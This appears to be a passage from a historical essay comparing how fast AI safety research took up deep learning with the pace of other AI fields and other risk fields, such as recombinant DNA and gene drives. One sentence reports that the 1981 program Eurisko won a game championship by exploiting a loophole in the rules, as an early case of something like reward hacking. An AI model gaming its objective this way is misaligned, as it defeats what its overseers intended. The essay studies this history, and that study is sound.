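On photographs in 100 categories, a modern 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, while a five-layer network of a 1998 design had 4.9%. The modern network was more accurate, but the probabilities it gave its answers were far too high. Dividing all the scores by one number *T* before turning them into probabilities reduced the modern network's calibration error to 1.3%. For example, if one of two categories scores 3 points higher than the other, its probability falls from 95% to 82% when *T*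 = 2. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Guo and colleagues assumed that new data would resemble the data used to choose *T*. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 study in which calibration got worse when the data changed. The correction may therefore be least reliable in the unfamiliar conditions that worried Yudkowsky and Russell.

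In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) sought to prove properties of neural networks instead of relying on test statistics. They studied 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers had developed these networks as a possible replacement for a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network that passes every test could still give bad advice in situations the tests didn't cover.

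Each hidden unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If we knew which case applied to every unit, the whole network would be linear and a standard algorithm could check it, but with 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that breaks a given rule, and if none exists, the rule holds. It puts off deciding which case applies to each unit for as long as it can, and often it had to decide this for only about a tenth of the units before the rest followed.

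Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Some rules took days to check, and the proofs were not fully rigorous because the program rounded numbers. Their work was still much closer to the guarantees that MIRI wanted than anything else in this group of papers, but the networks they checked were much smaller than AlexNet, in which a single layer can have 4,096 units.

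### Does this count as safety research?

| Work | Date | Months after AlexNet | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | November 2013 | 13 | Understand networks and improve them |
| Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 | 14 | Understand what networks learn |
| Simonyan and colleagues | December 2013 | 14 | Understand what networks learn |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | December 2014 | 26 | Explain a flaw and train better networks |
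| Bolukbasi and colleagues | July 2016 | 45 | Avoid amplifying gender stereotypes |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | October 2016 | 48 | Detect errors, for medicine and AI safety |
| Katz and colleagues | February 2017 | 52 | Certify safety-critical systems |
| Guo and colleagues | June 2017 | 56 | Make confidence reliable in cars and medicine |

Judging by stated purpose, only Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper clearly qualifies as AI safety research. They wrote that estimating when a model is wrong is of great concern to AI safety, and cited the June 2016 agenda. Their paper came out four months after that agenda, so counting it does not shorten the lag. If we counted any paper meant to prevent harm, we would add Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper from July 2016, which still came a month after the agenda. Stated purposes are also an imperfect guide to what researchers believed. Ilya Sutskever, who helped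 build AlexNet, co-wrote the December 2013 paper on adversarial examples and co-founded OpenAI two years later. He may already have been thinking about advanced AI, though the paper does not mention it.

The answer is very different if we define safety research by topic. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers verification, testing, adversarial attacks and interpretability, and Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety is similarly broad. By these definitions, safety research on networks like AlexNet began 13 months after AlexNet. If we count all deep networks, it began before AlexNet. In a 2009 report cited by Zeiler and Fergus, Erhan and colleagues searched for the image that most strongly activates a unit.

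We could also count any work that safety researchers later used. Adversarial examples would clearly qualify, since Fuxin Li's grant from the Future of Life Institute was for predicting when deep networks would fail on them. It is less clear whether to date them from their discovery in December 2013 or from the grant in July 2015.

| Test | First work that passes | Months after AlexNet | Months after DQN preprint | Months after AlphaGo paper |
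|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hendrycks and Gimpel, October 2016 | 48 | 34 | 9 |
| Topic | Zeiler and Fergus, November 2013 | 13 | −1 | −26 |
| Later use, by date of discovery | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | 14 | 0 | −25 |
| Later use, by date of use | Li's grant, July 2015 | 33 | 19 | −6 |

The table covers only the outside papers and their use. If the June 2016 agenda is included, the lag from AlexNet is 44 months under the purpose test.

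The topic test would probably shorten the majority lag too, since a few organisations working on decision theory would soon be a small part of such a broad field. But it would also include decades of work on checking other kinds of software, so the effect is hard to predict without a count. The test causes a worse problem for the excess lag. These papers are mainstream AI research, so if we count them as safety research, we are partly comparing mainstream researchers with themselves, and the excess lag will tend towards zero whatever the AI risk community did.

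The purpose test therefore seems the fairest way to judge whether the AI risk community was slow, since under the other tests the community would get credit for work it neither did nor funded. Later use is more relevant to how much the delay mattered.

### What the delay cost

The delay did little harm if other people would have done the research anyway, and they did do much of it. Google employees wrote most of the early work on adversarial examples. The US National Science Foundation supported Zeiler and Fergus, the European Research Council supported Simonyan and colleagues, and Intel partly funded Katz and colleagues. There were also good reasons to do the work that had nothing to do with advanced AI. Zeiler and Fergus's work led them to a more accurate network, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples slightly reduced errors on ordinary digits. A safety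 researcher who took up these subjects in 2013 might only have duplicated some of this work.

This argument is weaker for problems that brought no such reward. Hendrycks and Gimpel's basic method for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs used the highest probability a classifier assigned to any class, and AlexNet already produced these probabilities in 2012. Yet in late 2016 they still called the problem underexplored, and one of their contributions was a standard set of tests for it. Someone with a strong interest in safety could probably have done this work two or three years earlier.

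The outside work also left out most of what the AI risk community worried about. In nearly all of these experiments, people already knew the right answer. Anyone can see that an altered photograph of a bus is not an ostrich, and Katz and colleagues could write down what a collision-avoidance system must never do. None of the eight papers deals with how to give a system good goals, how to supervise one whose work people can't judge, or systems more capable than their overseers. Of the five problems in the June 2016 agenda, the papers bear directly on only one, failure in unfamiliar conditions.

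Researchers outside the safety field had sometimes run into the other problems by accident. In 1981 Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko helped win a US role-playing game championship by exploiting a loophole in the rules, an early case of something like reward hacking. But the first papers on deep networks dealt mainly with classifiers, and researchers did not train deep networks on human comparisons or test them in the gridworlds until 2017. If the delay did harm, it probably did the most on these problems, because fewer other people were working on them.

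### What safety researchers took up

Safety researchers saw adversarial examples as a problem beyond image recognition. The June 2016 agenda warned that a reward function learned by a neural network might also be vulnerable to them, so an agent could collect a high reward for something nobody wanted. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited Goodfellow and colleagues alongside that agenda as evidence that classifiers can be confidently wrong. Katz and colleagues treated resistance to adversarial examples as a safety requirement and proved that it held in small regions around some inputs.

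The visualisation work led into interpretability research. In November 2017, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the agenda, and colleagues at Google published a refined version of the method of adjusting an image to activate part of a network.

Adversarial robustness is still an unsolved problem after more than a decade of work on attacks and defences. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. Proof methods have spread to more kinds of network. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Katz and colleagues' algorithm to verify convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet.

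Interpretability research has moved from image classifiers to language models. Many researchers now look for meaningful combinations of units instead of single ones, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. In 2025 Anthropic used this approach to trace some of the steps one of its Claude models took to reach its answers, though the method captured only part of what the model was doing.

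## How long AI research itself took to accept deep learning

The early papers on adversarial examples and network visualisation came from researchers who already worked with neural networks. Most AI researchers in 2012 did not, and some parts of AI took another three to five years to switch to them. If specialists needed that long, a small group with few machine learning researchers might be expected to need at least as long.

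### Speech and images

Speech recognition researchers turned to deep learning first. Since the 1970s, many systems had used hidden Markov models, which identify words partly by how likely each is to follow the one before. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft to try neural networks instead. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, he and two students took only months to match a system that a very large company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of his students took the method to Google, which soon used it on Android phones. Speech researchers therefore had good evidence for deep learning before AlexNet.

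Early neural speech systems usually kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the part that scored the sounds, so the change is hard to see in word counts. Papers on speech and language mentioned hidden Markov models more often than neural networks until 2015.

Computer vision adopted deep learning very quickly after AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, lists six teams for 2012, of which only the Toronto team used a deep network. In 2013, about a year later, the great majority of entries used one, and in 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did.

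Newcomers account for some of this. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined. But established researchers changed too. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman were on the Oxford team that entered the 2012 contest with hand-designed features and got an error of 27.0%. By December 2013 the same three had published their paper on what deep networks learn. Others mixed the methods, such as the Amsterdam team that won the 2013 contest for locating objects by using hand-designed colour features and then rescoring the results with a neural network.

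### Translation and other language tasks

Translation took longer. The standard "phrase-based" systems cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations of each, and gave every candidate translation *t* of a sentence *s* a score:

score(*t*) = Σ *λ*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ(*s*, *t*)

Each *h*ᵢ measures one thing, such as how fluent the translation is, and *λ*ᵢ is its weight. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes how researchers at first used neural networks only as parts of such systems. They could add a network as one more *h*ᵢ without changing the rest.

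In 2014 several groups proposed using a single network for the whole job. It predicts the translation one word at a time, so the probability of a complete translation is a product:

*P*(*t* given *s*) = Π *P*(word *k* of *t*, given the earlier words of *t* and all of *s*)

The programme of the annual translation contest WMT (2015) lists a neural system from Montreal and several phrase-based ones, including one from Edinburgh and Johns Hopkins. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016) describes the neural systems that Edinburgh entered a year later, which translated between English and four other languages in both directions. These systems did better than phrase-based rivals.

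*Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) reports, citing another work, that only one neural system entered in 2015 and that every system was neural in 2017. "Every" may be a slight exaggeration, but neural systems must have become the majority in 2016 or 2017, four or five years after AlexNet.

Machine translation researchers had practical reasons to wait before adopting deep learning. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) notes that neural systems took a lot of time and computing power to train on large datasets, which slowed experiments. In human evaluations, Google's new system made 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based one on many language pairs. Google described the system in September 2016, three months after the first full safety agenda on machine learning was published.

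Researchers working on other language tasks had promising results much earlier. *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* describes a 2008 model by Collobert and Weston that shared what it had learned about words between tasks. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) credits Collobert and others with showing that a simple deep learning system could beat most of the best methods on several tasks, such as finding names in a text. Most researchers still used simpler models, such as logistic regression, with hand-designed features.

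The turn to deep learning came around 2015. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) looked at the most frequent words in papers from several conferences. At ACL, a leading language conference, "Bayesian" and "logistic" were prominent in 2013, and terms for neural models were the most frequent in 2015. In an essay that year, Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, compared deep learning to a tsunami and wrote that it had hit the main conferences with full force in 2015. The field changed again after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model based on the transformer.

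The acceptance of deep learning in reinforcement learning is harder to date. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, found a rapid rise in abstracts that mentioned reinforcement learning, and attributed it to AlphaGo's win in October 2015. She called the effect immediate, but DeepMind didn't announce the win until January 2016, so outsiders can't have responded before then. Her count also includes reinforcement learning without neural networks, so it shows when the subject became popular rather than when its researchers accepted deep learning.

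| Part of AI | Older methods | Sign of the change | Years after AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Hidden Markov models | Microsoft project in 2009, then use on Android phones | Began 3 years before |
| Computer vision | Hand-designed features | Most ImageNet entries, 2013 | 1 |
| Other language tasks | Logistic regression and similar models | Most frequent terms at ACL, 2015 | 3 |
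| Translation | Phrase-based systems | Most contest systems, 2016 or 2017 | 4–5 |

### Counts across AI research

Several groups have counted deep learning papers across much larger collections. Most of them used arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints.

Karen Hao's team at MIT Technology Review downloaded all 16,625 abstracts in arXiv's artificial intelligence section up to November 2018. Neural networks competed with Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods through the 1990s and 2000s, and pulled ahead after 2012. Her chart's scale stops at 40%, so fewer than half of the abstracts seem to have mentioned neural networks even in 2018. Hao cautions that arXiv holds only a fraction of each year's research.

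However, search errors could hide a majority. If the search found 70% of the papers on neural networks and wrongly included 2% of the others, a true share of 50% would appear as 36%. These error rates are invented but plausible, so neural networks could have had a majority by 2018 that the chart doesn't show.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, covered about 134,000 papers from all of computer science and statistical machine learning. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into 28 topics, two of which were about deep learning. Each word in a topic has a weight. They added up the weights of the topic's words that appeared in an abstract, and counted the paper as deep learning if:

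total weight ≥ 0.5 × the largest weight in the topic

By this rule, deep learning made up 3% of papers before 2012 and 15% afterwards. These percentages depend heavily on the rule. A stricter version left only 1,604 papers instead of about 15,000, although a random sample of the 1,604 looked no more relevant. The fivefold rise is more informative than either percentage, and the rise was similar among the most cited papers. The 15% is a share of computer science papers, including those on subjects such as cryptography and programming languages, so we can't compare it with a share of AI safety research.

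Other counts show change in the same direction. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) found a steady rise from 2012 to 2014 in abstracts that mention neural networks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that deep learning preprints grew almost sixfold in five years. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports that at NeurIPS and AAAI, researchers barely used terms such as "convolutional neural network" before 2012 and used them extensively afterwards, while support vector machines and Bayesian methods became less popular.

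*Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* counted words in papers from AAAI, the broader of the two conferences. In its counts, kernel methods, which use functions that measure how similar two examples are, were popular in 2012, and neural networks had replaced them by 2016. The counts include only papers that were also on arXiv, of which there were few in the early years.

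*Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) used a different source, 257,000 papers from the OpenAlex database. It grouped topics that often appear in the same papers, then measured how closely each group was linked to the rest of AI and how well developed it was internally. Deep learning was a "niche" in 2010–14, well developed but poorly connected to other work. In 2015–19 it was both well developed and central. Five-year periods are too long to give a precise lag, but the results suggest that AI as a whole turned to deep learning in the mid-2010s.

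### Resistance before AlexNet

Neural networks had long been out of favour. Communications of the ACM reports that they had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s. They returned in the 1990s, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave them only one of the 27 chapters in their standard textbook. Researchers outside the leading AI departments did most of the work on neural networks, and often preferred to call their subject machine learning.

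The two groups had little contact. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were interested. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, withdrew a paper from a leading vision conference early in 2012, months before AlexNet's win. He complained in a letter that the paper's reviews were too poor to answer.

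Few people expected the change. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that if someone had predicted in 2011 that deep learning would soon be front-page news, his colleagues would have assumed the person was on drugs.

### Calculating the excess lag

One way to measure safety research's excess lag behind mainstream AI is from the start of dedicated work. For safety this is the agenda of June 2016, 44 months after AlexNet. The nearest equivalent in translation is the set of papers from 2014 that proposed translating with a single network. If we date these to September 2014, when two of the best known appeared, the lag is 23 months:

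excess lag = 44 − 23 = 21 months

The comparison is imperfect because the translation papers reported working systems, while the safety agenda proposed research. Counting from Muehlhauser's 2013 post would make safety look quicker than translation, but that post did not start a programme of work.

The other measure is the majority lag. Neural networks probably did not account for more than half of safety preprints and forum posts until after 2018, which makes the lag at least seven years, counting by calendar year.

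| Compared with | Lag to dedicated work | Excess lag | Majority lag | Excess lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0 months | 44 months | 1 year | At least 6 years |
| Translation | 23 months | 21 months | 4–5 years | At least 2 years |
| AI preprints | – | – | Possibly 7 years or more | Unclear, possibly none |

The last row relies on Hao's chart and is the least certain, because her search probably missed many papers. The safety figure is uncertain too, because it comes mostly from the Alignment Forum. Among conference papers on safety, the share involving neural networks may have passed one half earlier. If that happened in 2016 or 2017, safety researchers were no slower than machine translation researchers.

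Safety research was therefore clearly slower to begin dedicated work on deep learning than computer vision was, and probably somewhat slower than translation. It may not have been slower than AI as a whole.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Mainstream researchers had more to lose from changing methods. Someone who had spent ten years on phrase-based translation had software, students and a reputation that depended on it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews economic work on why people stay with a dominant technology. The more people use a method, the more tools and trained workers there are for it, which makes it more attractive to the next person. The paper also cites a model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when everyone would benefit from continued work on an alternative.

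Unlike the specialists, AI risk researchers did not have careers and unfinished problems tied to support vector machines or phrase tables. They also did not need to know how to train an image classifier to see that neural networks might matter. On this argument, a fair benchmark for them would be shorter than the specialists' own lag. However, they did have careers and unfinished problems in logic and decision theory.

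The specialists' past work on older methods may also explain less of their delay than it seems to. Oxford's vision researchers and Edinburgh's translation researchers had both done a great deal of that work, yet the Oxford group published on deep networks within 14 months of losing to one, and Edinburgh entered neural translation systems a year after its phrase-based entry. Translation researchers may have waited until 2016 mostly because neural systems had not yet clearly beaten theirs.

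Safety researchers had a reason to act on weaker evidence than other AI researchers. A machine translation researcher loses little by waiting for a new method to prove better, since adopting it takes perhaps a year. Someone who wants safety methods to be ready before advanced AI arrives can't wait for proof that a technique will lead to it. Paul Christiano's 2016 argument for working on neural networks required only a more than 10% chance that AI of the existing kind would become general. A translation researcher who saw a 10% chance that a new method would succeed would sensibly have kept using the old one.

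There are also good reasons to expect safety researchers to be slower. Vision and translation had contests with public scores, so a team that ignored neural networks found out within a year that it was losing. No contest could show MIRI that research on logic was the wrong preparation for advanced AI. Mainstream researchers also adopted neural networks as a tool that improved their results at once, whereas safety researchers had to study the networks themselves, and in 2013 it was not obvious what useful work they could do.

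The history of AI was another reason for caution. As late as January 2019, Domingos, a respected machine learning researcher, expected a different technique to dominate in the 2020s. He pointed out to Hao that this had happened in almost every decade, from symbolic methods in the 1970s to support vector machines in the 2000s. Anyone who believed the pattern would continue could reasonably prefer safety research that did not depend on a particular technique. The forecast was wrong, since neural networks have remained dominant.

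The slow acceptance of deep learning elsewhere in AI is a better excuse for safety researchers' inattention to it in 2013 than in 2015. In 2013, a safety researcher who asked experts in language or general AI about deep learning would have heard considerable doubt. By the end of 2014, when MIRI published an agenda with no topic on neural networks, almost every ImageNet team was using them, Google had put them on phones, and machine translation researchers had begun to build complete systems from them.

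## How fast other risk fields responded to new technologies

Specialists in other kinds of risk have also had to work out what might go wrong with a new technology. In this respect, the time they took to respond is a better comparison for AI safety than the time vision or translation researchers took.

For each technology we can try to date four events: the result that made it practical, the first published warning by specialists, the first research programme on its dangers, and the first rule or standard written for it. Sometimes a new field forms because nobody's job covers the danger, and sometimes a field that already studies a danger has to change its subject because the technology has changed. AI safety is in the second group, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were working on AI risk before AlexNet.

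### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. After she mentioned the plan on a summer course, her instructor Robert Pollack urged Berg to stop the experiment, because bacteria carrying a cancer gene might spread among people (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's laboratory made a hybrid molecule that October but never put it into bacteria.

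In March 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer went further by showing that bacteria would copy the joined DNA as they multiplied. They used antibiotic-resistance genes instead of a tumour virus. Boyer described the work at a conference in June, where the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. *Science* published their letter in September, six months after the experiment.

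A second letter, in July 1974, asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict guidelines. By May a committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was reviewing a proposed programme to develop and test safer bacteria.

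NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014); the National Library of Medicine gives July. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

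Recombinant DNA safety was mostly a new field. Microbiologists already had safety procedures, but many of the people working with recombinant DNA were biochemists who weren't used to them.

### CRISPR and gene drives

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half its offspring on average. If a drive copies itself successfully in a fraction *c* of cases, the proportion of offspring that inherit it is:

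(1 + *c*) / 2

With *c* = 0.9, 95% of the offspring inherit the drive. Suppose it starts on 1% of the relevant chromosomes in a population, does its carriers no harm, and the animals mate at random. If *q* is its share in one generation, its share in the next is:

*q*_next = *q* + *c* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

The drive reaches 99% in ten generations. A small release could therefore change a whole wild population, perhaps across several countries.

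By 2014, Austin Burt's proposal for gene drives that work by cutting DNA was more than ten years old, but researchers had struggled to make his design cut new targets. The gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, described in June 2012, made this much easier because a short guide molecule determines where it cuts. Just over two years later, in July 2014, Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues published *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, which warned that some published designs could make a species extinct and proposed ways to limit or reverse a drive.

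DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Safe Genes programme in September 2016. DARPA's *Setting a Safe Course for Gene Editing Research* (2016) explains that ordinary containment was not designed for organisms that people intend to release. In July 2017 the agency chose seven teams and planned to spend $65 million over four years (DARPA's *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* (2017)). One team worked on "daisy drives", which lose parts as they spread until they stop. The programme's budget of roughly $16 million a year was larger than Farquhar's $9 million forecast for AI safety spending in 2017, which excluded the OpenAI grant.

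The date of the first rule is much less clear:

- In a December 2016 decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, governments noted that an existing call for precaution could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.
- In December 2017 funders and supporters of the research published voluntary principles (Emerson, James and colleagues (2017), *Principles for gene drive research*).
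- In November 2018 governments agreed that research and analysis were needed before anyone considered a release, as Intellectual Property Watch reported in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees Precautionary Approach Synthetic Biology* (2018).
- NIH requirements specific to gene-drive organisms took effect only on 30 September 2024 (NIH (2024)).

The first of these came four and a half years after CRISPR, and the last came more than twelve years after it. The NIH requirements are the closest equivalent to the 1976 guidelines, though the general rules on recombinant DNA already covered gene drives.

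The safety committee of iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, had discussed gene drives but expected to have several years to write a policy. *iGEM and Gene Drives* reports that a student team tried to build one only 11 months after a key demonstration in yeast. The attempt failed, and iGEM considers it a near miss.

The response to gene drives combined the two kinds. Biosafety specialists and regulators already existed, but some of the leading researchers on the dangers also wanted to build the drives.

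### Nanomaterials and the particle toxicologists

Particle toxicologists study what inhaled dust does to the body. They once mainly studied coal dust, quartz and asbestos. In the 1990s engineers began to make particles and fibres measured in nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. *Toxicogenomics to Improve Comprehension of the Mechanisms Underlying Responses* describes Sumio Iijima's discovery of carbon nanotubes in 1991, which is a useful starting point.

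In 2004, 13 years after Iijima's discovery of carbon nanotubes, Ken Donaldson and other European toxicologists set out a programme for "nanotoxicology" in an editorial. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering also published an influential report that year on the opportunities and uncertainties of nanotechnology. There had been earlier signs of concern, including a 1998 news headline in *Science* about whether nanotubes were the next asbestos.

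The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health set up a nanotechnology research centre in 2004. In December 2006 the city of Berkeley, California, began requiring companies to report the nanoparticles they made or used, one of the first rules of its kind. *Two Decades of Nanotoxicology* (Gonçalves, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that there were still no globally accepted exposure limits.

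The toxicologists could apply a theory they already had from asbestos, that long fibres are especially dangerous if they persist in the lungs. Some nanotubes are long and durable. By 2008 two groups had tested nanotubes in mice, one with 50 micrograms per animal and the other with 3 milligrams, 60 times as much. *Carbon Nanotubes in historical and future perspective* reports the criticism that both studies used a number of fibres at which even non-carcinogenic fibres had given positive results in rats.

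In *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles* (2012), Donaldson and Seaton wrote that earlier research usually began after a few exposed workers fell ill, but that toxicologists were now trying to predict disease before there was evidence of it. They thought this was better than waiting to "count bodies", but saw a risk of false alarms. They wrote that nanotoxicology had come to dominate the field. If we take 2012 as a rough majority date, the majority lag was at most 21 years from nanotubes and eight from the editorial.

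The nanotube case closely resembles AI safety, in that an established group studying one kind of hazard changed its subject when industry produced something new. But the toxicologists could test nanotubes with methods they had used on asbestos, while MIRI's theory of ideal agents did not provide ready-made experiments on neural networks.

### DNA by mail and worms on the internet

Biosecurity specialists, who try to prevent the deliberate misuse of biology, used to focus on controlling who could obtain samples of dangerous organisms. In July 2002, Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook, New York, reported that it had made infectious poliovirus using DNA pieces bought by mail order. Restricting access to samples was no longer enough, because anyone with enough skill might be able to make a virus from its published genetic sequence.

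In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed screening DNA orders. The company compares each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and a person checks suspicious matches and the customer's identity. The Sloan Foundation funded a study of possible controls that began in 2005. DNA synthesis companies agreed on screening standards in November 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in October 2010. The specialists already worried about engineered viruses, so what they tried to control changed more than their basic concern did.

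Computer security also had specialists before its technology changed. In the 1970s many of them studied how to stop people who shared one large computer from reading each other's secret files. Some wanted mathematical proof that a system was secure, which is similar to what MIRI later wanted from AI. Meanwhile, computers were being joined into networks, starting with the ARPANET in October 1969. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, an ARPANET engineer, warned that outsiders could get in too easily, partly because users chose easily guessed passwords.

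On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It exploited flaws in common software and guessed passwords, and it disabled thousands of machines. Within weeks DARPA set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the network's technical development, published a statement calling deliberate disruption of the internet unethical. Some unauthorised access to computers was already a crime in the United States before the program's release.

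The organised response came about a month after the worm and 19 years after the first ARPANET link. The first link is more comparable with AlexNet, because the worm was an accident caused by an existing technology. AI safety researchers had no similar emergency involving neural networks to prompt them in 2013.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things nearly always use the same form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop such a bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might fail too.

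On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells. Nobody could make mirror bacteria at the time, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. The first-mention lag is therefore negative, as it is for neural networks if we count Yudkowsky's 2008 warning. However, the mirror-bacteria warning came with a 299-page technical report, and Yudkowsky discussed neural networks in only a small part of one chapter.

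### Where AI safety falls

The table gives each lag in years. For computer networks, it counts the response team as a research programme. For AI safety, it counts Muehlhauser's August 2013 post as the warning and the June 2016 agenda as the programme. It leaves out rules for AI because safety researchers' turn to neural networks was a change in research, not regulation.

| Technology and starting date | Who responded | Published warning | Research programme | Rule or standard |
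|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, March 1973 | Mostly a new field | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Made-to-order DNA, July 2002 | An existing field | About 2 | About 3 | 7.3 |
| **Neural networks in AI safety, October 2012** | **An existing field** | **0.9** | **3.7** | **–** |
| Gene drives, June 2012 | A mixture | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Nanomaterials, 1991 | An existing field | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Computer networks, October 1969 | An existing field | 4.2 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
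| Mirror bacteria, no starting date yet | A mixture | Before the capability | – | – |

AI safety took longer to start a programme than the fields that responded to recombinant DNA and made-to-order DNA, but less time than the others. If we count from the DQN preprint instead, its lag is 2.5 years, and only the response to recombinant DNA was faster. If we count from the AlphaGo paper, its lag is five months, the shortest in the table.

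However, a research agenda costs less to produce than a research programme. Amodei and colleagues could publish theirs without the $65 million that DARPA planned for Safe Genes. The 2015 grants are more like Safe Genes in that they paid for research. They came 2.8 years after AlexNet, but little of the money went to work on neural networks.

### How fragile the ranking is

With this few cases, a single case can change the result, so the next table gives the median lag to a research programme with each case left out in turn. For comparison, AI safety's lag from AlexNet is 3.7 years.

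| Cases included | Median lag in years | AI safety compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4.2 | Somewhat faster |
| Without recombinant DNA | 8.6 | Much faster |
| Without made-to-order DNA | 8.6 | Much faster |
| Without gene drives | 8.0 | Much faster |
| Without nanomaterials | 3.6 | About the same |
| Without computer networks | 3.6 | About the same |

The starting dates matter as much. If we count the response in computer security from the Morris worm, the median for all five falls to about three years, and AI safety is slower than the median. If we start recombinant DNA with the hybrid molecule of October 1971, its lag to a programme rises from 2.2 to 3.6 years, almost the same as AI safety's. Pollack's objection then comes before the technology, though it was not a published warning. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes another discussion of the hazards in the summer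 of 1971, at a school in Sicily where Berg lectured, so scientists were worrying about recombinant DNA well before the experiment we used as its starting point.

Only three of the five cases clearly match the kind of change that AI safety made. The lag before a programme began was about 3 years for made-to-order DNA, 13 for nanomaterials and 19 for computer networks, so AI safety was quicker than two of them. If the lag for computer networks is counted from the worm, AI safety was quicker than only one. These cases give little reason to call AI safety unusually slow, but three examples are too few to establish a normal speed.

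The choice of examples probably favours fast responses. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI*, Carl Shulman pointed out that people know of many historical examples of foresight because the foresight was good or had a large effect. Asilomar is famous for this reason. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015) looked for cases in which scientists called for a pause while they met to discuss the risks, and counted at least two, including Asilomar. Many technologies whose dangers specialists overlooked for decades never enter such comparisons. A fuller sample would probably make AI safety look faster.

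Earlier cases also influenced later ones. *Trust in Science* observes that the debate on using CRISPR to edit human embryos followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal discussions, then a published call for restraint, then a conference. Scientists who have Asilomar as a model can organise a response more quickly than those who had no model.

Another difference is that the biologists who raised the alarm worked on the technology themselves. Berg signed the 1974 letter about a technique his own laboratory had helped create, and Esvelt wanted to build gene drives. They understood the technology before most outsiders had heard of it, and could delay their own experiments. In 2012 the AI risk community was mostly made up of outsiders to deep learning. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study published by MIRI, found that leading scientists had done much to organise the response to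 recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. Asilomar is therefore a demanding standard by which to judge MIRI.

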